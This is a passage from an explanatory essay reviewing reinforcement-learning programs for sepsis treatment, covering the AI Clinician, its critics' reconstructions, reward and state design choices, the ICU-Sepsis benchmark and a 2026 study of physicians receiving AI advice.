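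The designers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, replied in March with *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They give the same explanation, that the estimate for the no-drug policy covers only the healthiest patients because it leaves out everyone who received a drug. Gottesman and colleagues had found this effect the year before. Komorowski and colleagues add that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressors than doctors give, whereas a program that favoured untreated patients would recommend fewer.

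This answers the charge that the program had learned to neglect patients. It doesn't show that the 84.5 is reliable, because that estimate comes from the same method and also depends on which patients happened to match. According to the reply, there is no sign that the program's score favours the least sick, but the reply includes no comparison of the patients who counted most with the rest. It does report that in 513 of the 750 cells, doctors took the recommended action more than 5% of the time. That makes the recommendations less unusual, but agreement could still be rare. Doctors who choose an action 5% of the time would match it three times in a row in one case out of 8,000.

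The original paper's second argument was that patients whose doses were closest to the recommended ones were the least likely to die. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for their own program, but also for a policy of random doses and a policy of no drugs. Very sick patients receive very large doses, so for almost any policy, the patients whose doses differ most from its recommendations are the ones most likely to die. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge another weakness in their version of the test. It averages the difference between the actual and recommended doses over a patient's stay, so somebody who received a litre more than recommended and later a litre less counts as a perfect match.

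None of this shows that the program was worse than the doctors, because the records contain too few patients who received the treatment it chose, and those patients may have been unusual.

### A reconstruction with different patients

Jeter and colleagues asked for the program's code in October 2018 but did not receive a link until the following February, so they built their own version. They used one-hour steps and data from 5,366 patients in the Boston database who had all received both fluids and vasopressors. About 40% of these patients died, compared with 19% in the original group. The best reconstructed policy scored about 40, and the doctors scored between 15 and 20. Yet for one patient, the program recommended no treatment for much of a 15-hour period in which average blood pressure stayed below 65 mmHg, the usual minimum.

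According to the reply, this was a different model with different patients, and choosing only patients who received both treatments removes one of the hardest decisions, whether to start a drug at all. The single patient's real doctors had also tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than ten hours with little or no increase in the vasopressor, so the records probably left out something relevant.

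The designers are right on all three points. The reconstruction shows that a policy learned this way can score well while ignoring dangerously low blood pressure in at least one patient. It does not estimate how often the AI Clinician would do that.

### Errors in the state

The objection to four-hour steps is stronger. Suppose a patient's pressure drops to 50 mmHg for an hour, a doctor starts a vasopressor, and the pressure stays at 75 for the next three hours. The four-hour average is 68.75, so the record shows a normal pressure and a dose of vasopressor. The average should inform the decision to treat, but it already includes the effect of the treatment. Jeter and colleagues warn that a program could learn from such records that patients with normal pressure need the drug. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is "quite coarse" and call it a first compromise between detail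 and the available data.

They defend the 750 cells with a simulation of 2.5 million patients under the doctors' policy. In the simulation, 22.47% of patients died and the average stay lasted 14.5 steps, compared with 22.5% and 14.4 steps in the records. This match is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model built by counting transitions reproduces the averages of its own records almost automatically. Its simulated patients enter and leave each cell as often as the real ones did, so the averages would match even without the Markov property. The match also doesn't test what would happen under other treatments.

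The original paper contains a better check. If the Markov property holds, a patient's chance of leaving a cell doesn't depend on how long they have been in it. The times patients spent in nearly all the cells fitted this pattern. The wide cell of the hot-water tank would have failed this test, because water that has been heating for longer is closer to leaving the cell. But the test can't show whether a cell mixes patients who need different treatment.

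Gottesman and colleagues repeated the clustering with 100 cells from four other random starts and compared each resulting policy's recommendations with the original's. They agreed on only 26% of treatment choices. When they compared policies built with 100 and 200 cells, agreement fell to 14%. Picking at random among the 25 actions would give 4%. A patient's recommended dose therefore depended heavily on where the clustering placed the cell boundaries.

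Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, tried to place the boundaries better. Before clustering, they combined the measurements in the way that best tracked treatment, severity and death, and they added the treatments of the previous 12 hours. Patients in and out of septic shock, the most severe form of the illness, then shared cells less often. Liu and colleagues warn that when sicker and healthier patients do share a cell, the program tends towards too little treatment, as it would in the invented example. Their own 200 cells didn't clearly solve this, because the estimated value of the doctors' policy was still not statistically different from that of giving no vasopressors and the lowest level of fluid.

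### Survival or blood pressure?

Jeter and colleagues also criticized the reward. They argue that the program can't learn the essential link between the drugs and blood pressure because the reward depends only on survival. Komorowski and colleagues answer that patients care about survival, that trials of different blood pressure targets found no difference in deaths, and that treatments that improve short-term measurements have sometimes reduced long-term survival.

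The designers' case for rewarding survival is stronger than the case for rewarding blood pressure. Blood pressure is a proxy for health, and a program rewarded for raising it could keep giving fluid that later harms the patient. The state also included blood pressure, so the program could in principle learn how it relates to survival. Learning from survival is difficult, though, because one reward has to account for about 14 decisions, and some combinations of cell and treatment occur in only a handful of records.

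Potential-based shaping would not have helped, because it leaves the best policy unchanged and the AI Clinician had already calculated that policy exactly for its model. Any blood pressure reward that changed the recommendations would also have changed the goal.

Liu and colleagues tested an intermediate reward equal to the fall in a patient's predicted risk of death during each step. It reduced the average recommended fluid from 485 to 419 mL per four hours. The share of doctors' decisions that the program classed as clearly inferior fell from 69.9% to 64.0%, though closer agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients would do better. Apart from discounting, these rewards add up to the difference between the first and last predicted risks, much like a potential-based reward. But there was no correction at the end of the stay, so a low predicted risk just before the end earned a reward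 in addition to the one for survival, which may be why the recommendations changed.

### Changing one choice at a time

In 2017, Aniruddh Raghu and colleagues replaced the cells with a neural network so the program could use continuous measurements. One of their programs still used four-hour steps, based its reward only on survival, and left past treatments out of the state.

In *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, Lu, Shahn and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. Their baseline program, also a neural network, worked in one-hour steps. Its state included past treatments, and its reward was the change in predicted risk of death. They ended each step when a treatment began and moved later measurements into the next step, which prevents the mix-up of cause and effect described above. Then they changed one choice at a time and recorded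 how often each version recommended any dose.

| Version | Time with vasopressors | Time with fluids |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors, one-hour steps | 16% | 40% |
| Basic program | 60% | 32% |
| Without past treatments | 100% | Almost 100% |
| With another type of memory network | 77% | 39% |
| With four-hour steps | 71% | 68% |
| Doctors, four-hour steps | 26% | 49% |

The third row is the only one that Lu and colleagues can clearly call a mistake. Harm from these treatments builds up, and doctors hold back when a patient has already had a lot. A program without data on earlier doses accounts for the benefit of the next dose but not the accumulated harm, so it recommends treatment all the time. Three earlier neural-network studies of sepsis left out past treatments, but the AI Clinician's measurements included treatments received and the patient's fluid balance.

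The other rows have no correct answer to compare with. When the reward depended almost entirely on how long the patient survived, the program recommended the highest level of fluid 40% of the time, compared with 13% for the basic version. Even when the same training was repeated from different random starts, the share of time with vasopressors ranged from 52% to 73%. The estimated values of these policies were too similar to show which was best.

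This extra treatment went to the wrong patients. For patients with mild organ failure, the programs were five to seven times as likely as doctors to recommend vasopressors. Doctors often gave the sickest patients the highest doses, but the programs rarely recommended them, as one of Raghu's papers had also reported. Gottesman and colleagues saw the same pattern and suggest that it arises because nearly all very sick patients receive aggressive treatment and many die anyway. With no records of untreated patients who were this sick, a program may recommend something else.

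The list of actions can also distort a policy. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program control only when to put a patient on a ventilator, it ventilated patients noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognize patients who needed treatment, but ventilation was the only treatment it could choose. The excess disappeared once the program could also give fluids and vasopressors.

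### A benchmark built from the same design

*ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turned the AI Clinician's design into a public test for learning algorithms. Its simulator has 716 states and the same 25 actions, and in each state it allows only treatments that doctors had used there more than 20 times. The reward is 1 for survival and 0 for death. The discount factor was raised to 1, because a factor of 0.99 also rewards a shorter stay, so a policy's value is the share of patients who live.

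Under the doctors' policy, 78% of simulated patients survive. The survival rate is also 78% when actions are chosen at random, and it is 88% under the best possible policy. Choudhary and colleagues attribute the random policy's good result to the way rare treatments were removed, because a program that picks a rare treatment gets a random common one instead.

Liu and colleagues describe another problem with such comparisons, which is that the modelled doctors choose at random within each state, in the proportions found in the records. In the invented cell above, the real doctors gave drugs to every severely ill patient, but the modelled doctors would give them to a random 40 out of 100 patients. The model therefore leaves out the benefit of choosing the right patients, and the ten-point gap between 78% and 88% doesn't estimate how many lives better treatment would save. Choudhary and colleagues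 say that nobody should use the simulator to guide medical practice.

It is a demanding test of algorithms. Q-learning levelled off at 84% survival after about 286,000 simulated patients, roughly 17 times as many as the records contain. The researchers also built 30 versions from different random starts and found no significant differences in their overall properties. This is consistent with the low agreement that Gottesman and colleagues found, because two models can have the same average survival and still recommend different drugs for the same patient.

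### Doctors who receive advice

A hospital would probably use such a program to advise doctors, who could ignore the advice. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied this arrangement with a different kind of program in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. The program finds past patients similar to the current one, estimates the risk of death under 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest risk for the next four hours.

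They first scored it on the records of 6,928 patients, again with importance sampling. Overall, its policy scored higher than the doctors'. Its advantage was significantly smaller in two kinds of complex case, those where the reasonable treatments varied widely and those where several organ systems were abnormal. In these cases, its estimated value was slightly below the doctors', but the difference was not statistically significant.

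In late 2025, 228 American critical care physicians each decided how to treat patients in up to six complex written cases. Five sepsis experts had rated every possible decision beforehand. Each physician handled one case without advice and received one of three kinds of advice on the others.

| Advice | Physicians' optimal decisions | If they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
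| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No kind of advice made a statistically significant difference compared with no advice. A single recommendation came closest (p = 0.077), and it led to significantly better decisions than a list of options to avoid. The physicians' decisions were far better than the recommendations they received. When a recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a plan one step away from it in fluid or vasopressor dose, and those plans were much more often optimal than plans further away. Sivaraman and colleagues think that a single recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider the case, and a few participants said so.

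The accuracy of a program's recommendations is therefore a poor predictor of how doctors will use them. The expert ratings also avoid the need to find past patients whose treatment happened to match a policy. But they measure agreement with experts, and the AI Clinician's designers had hoped to find better treatments than those experts already use.
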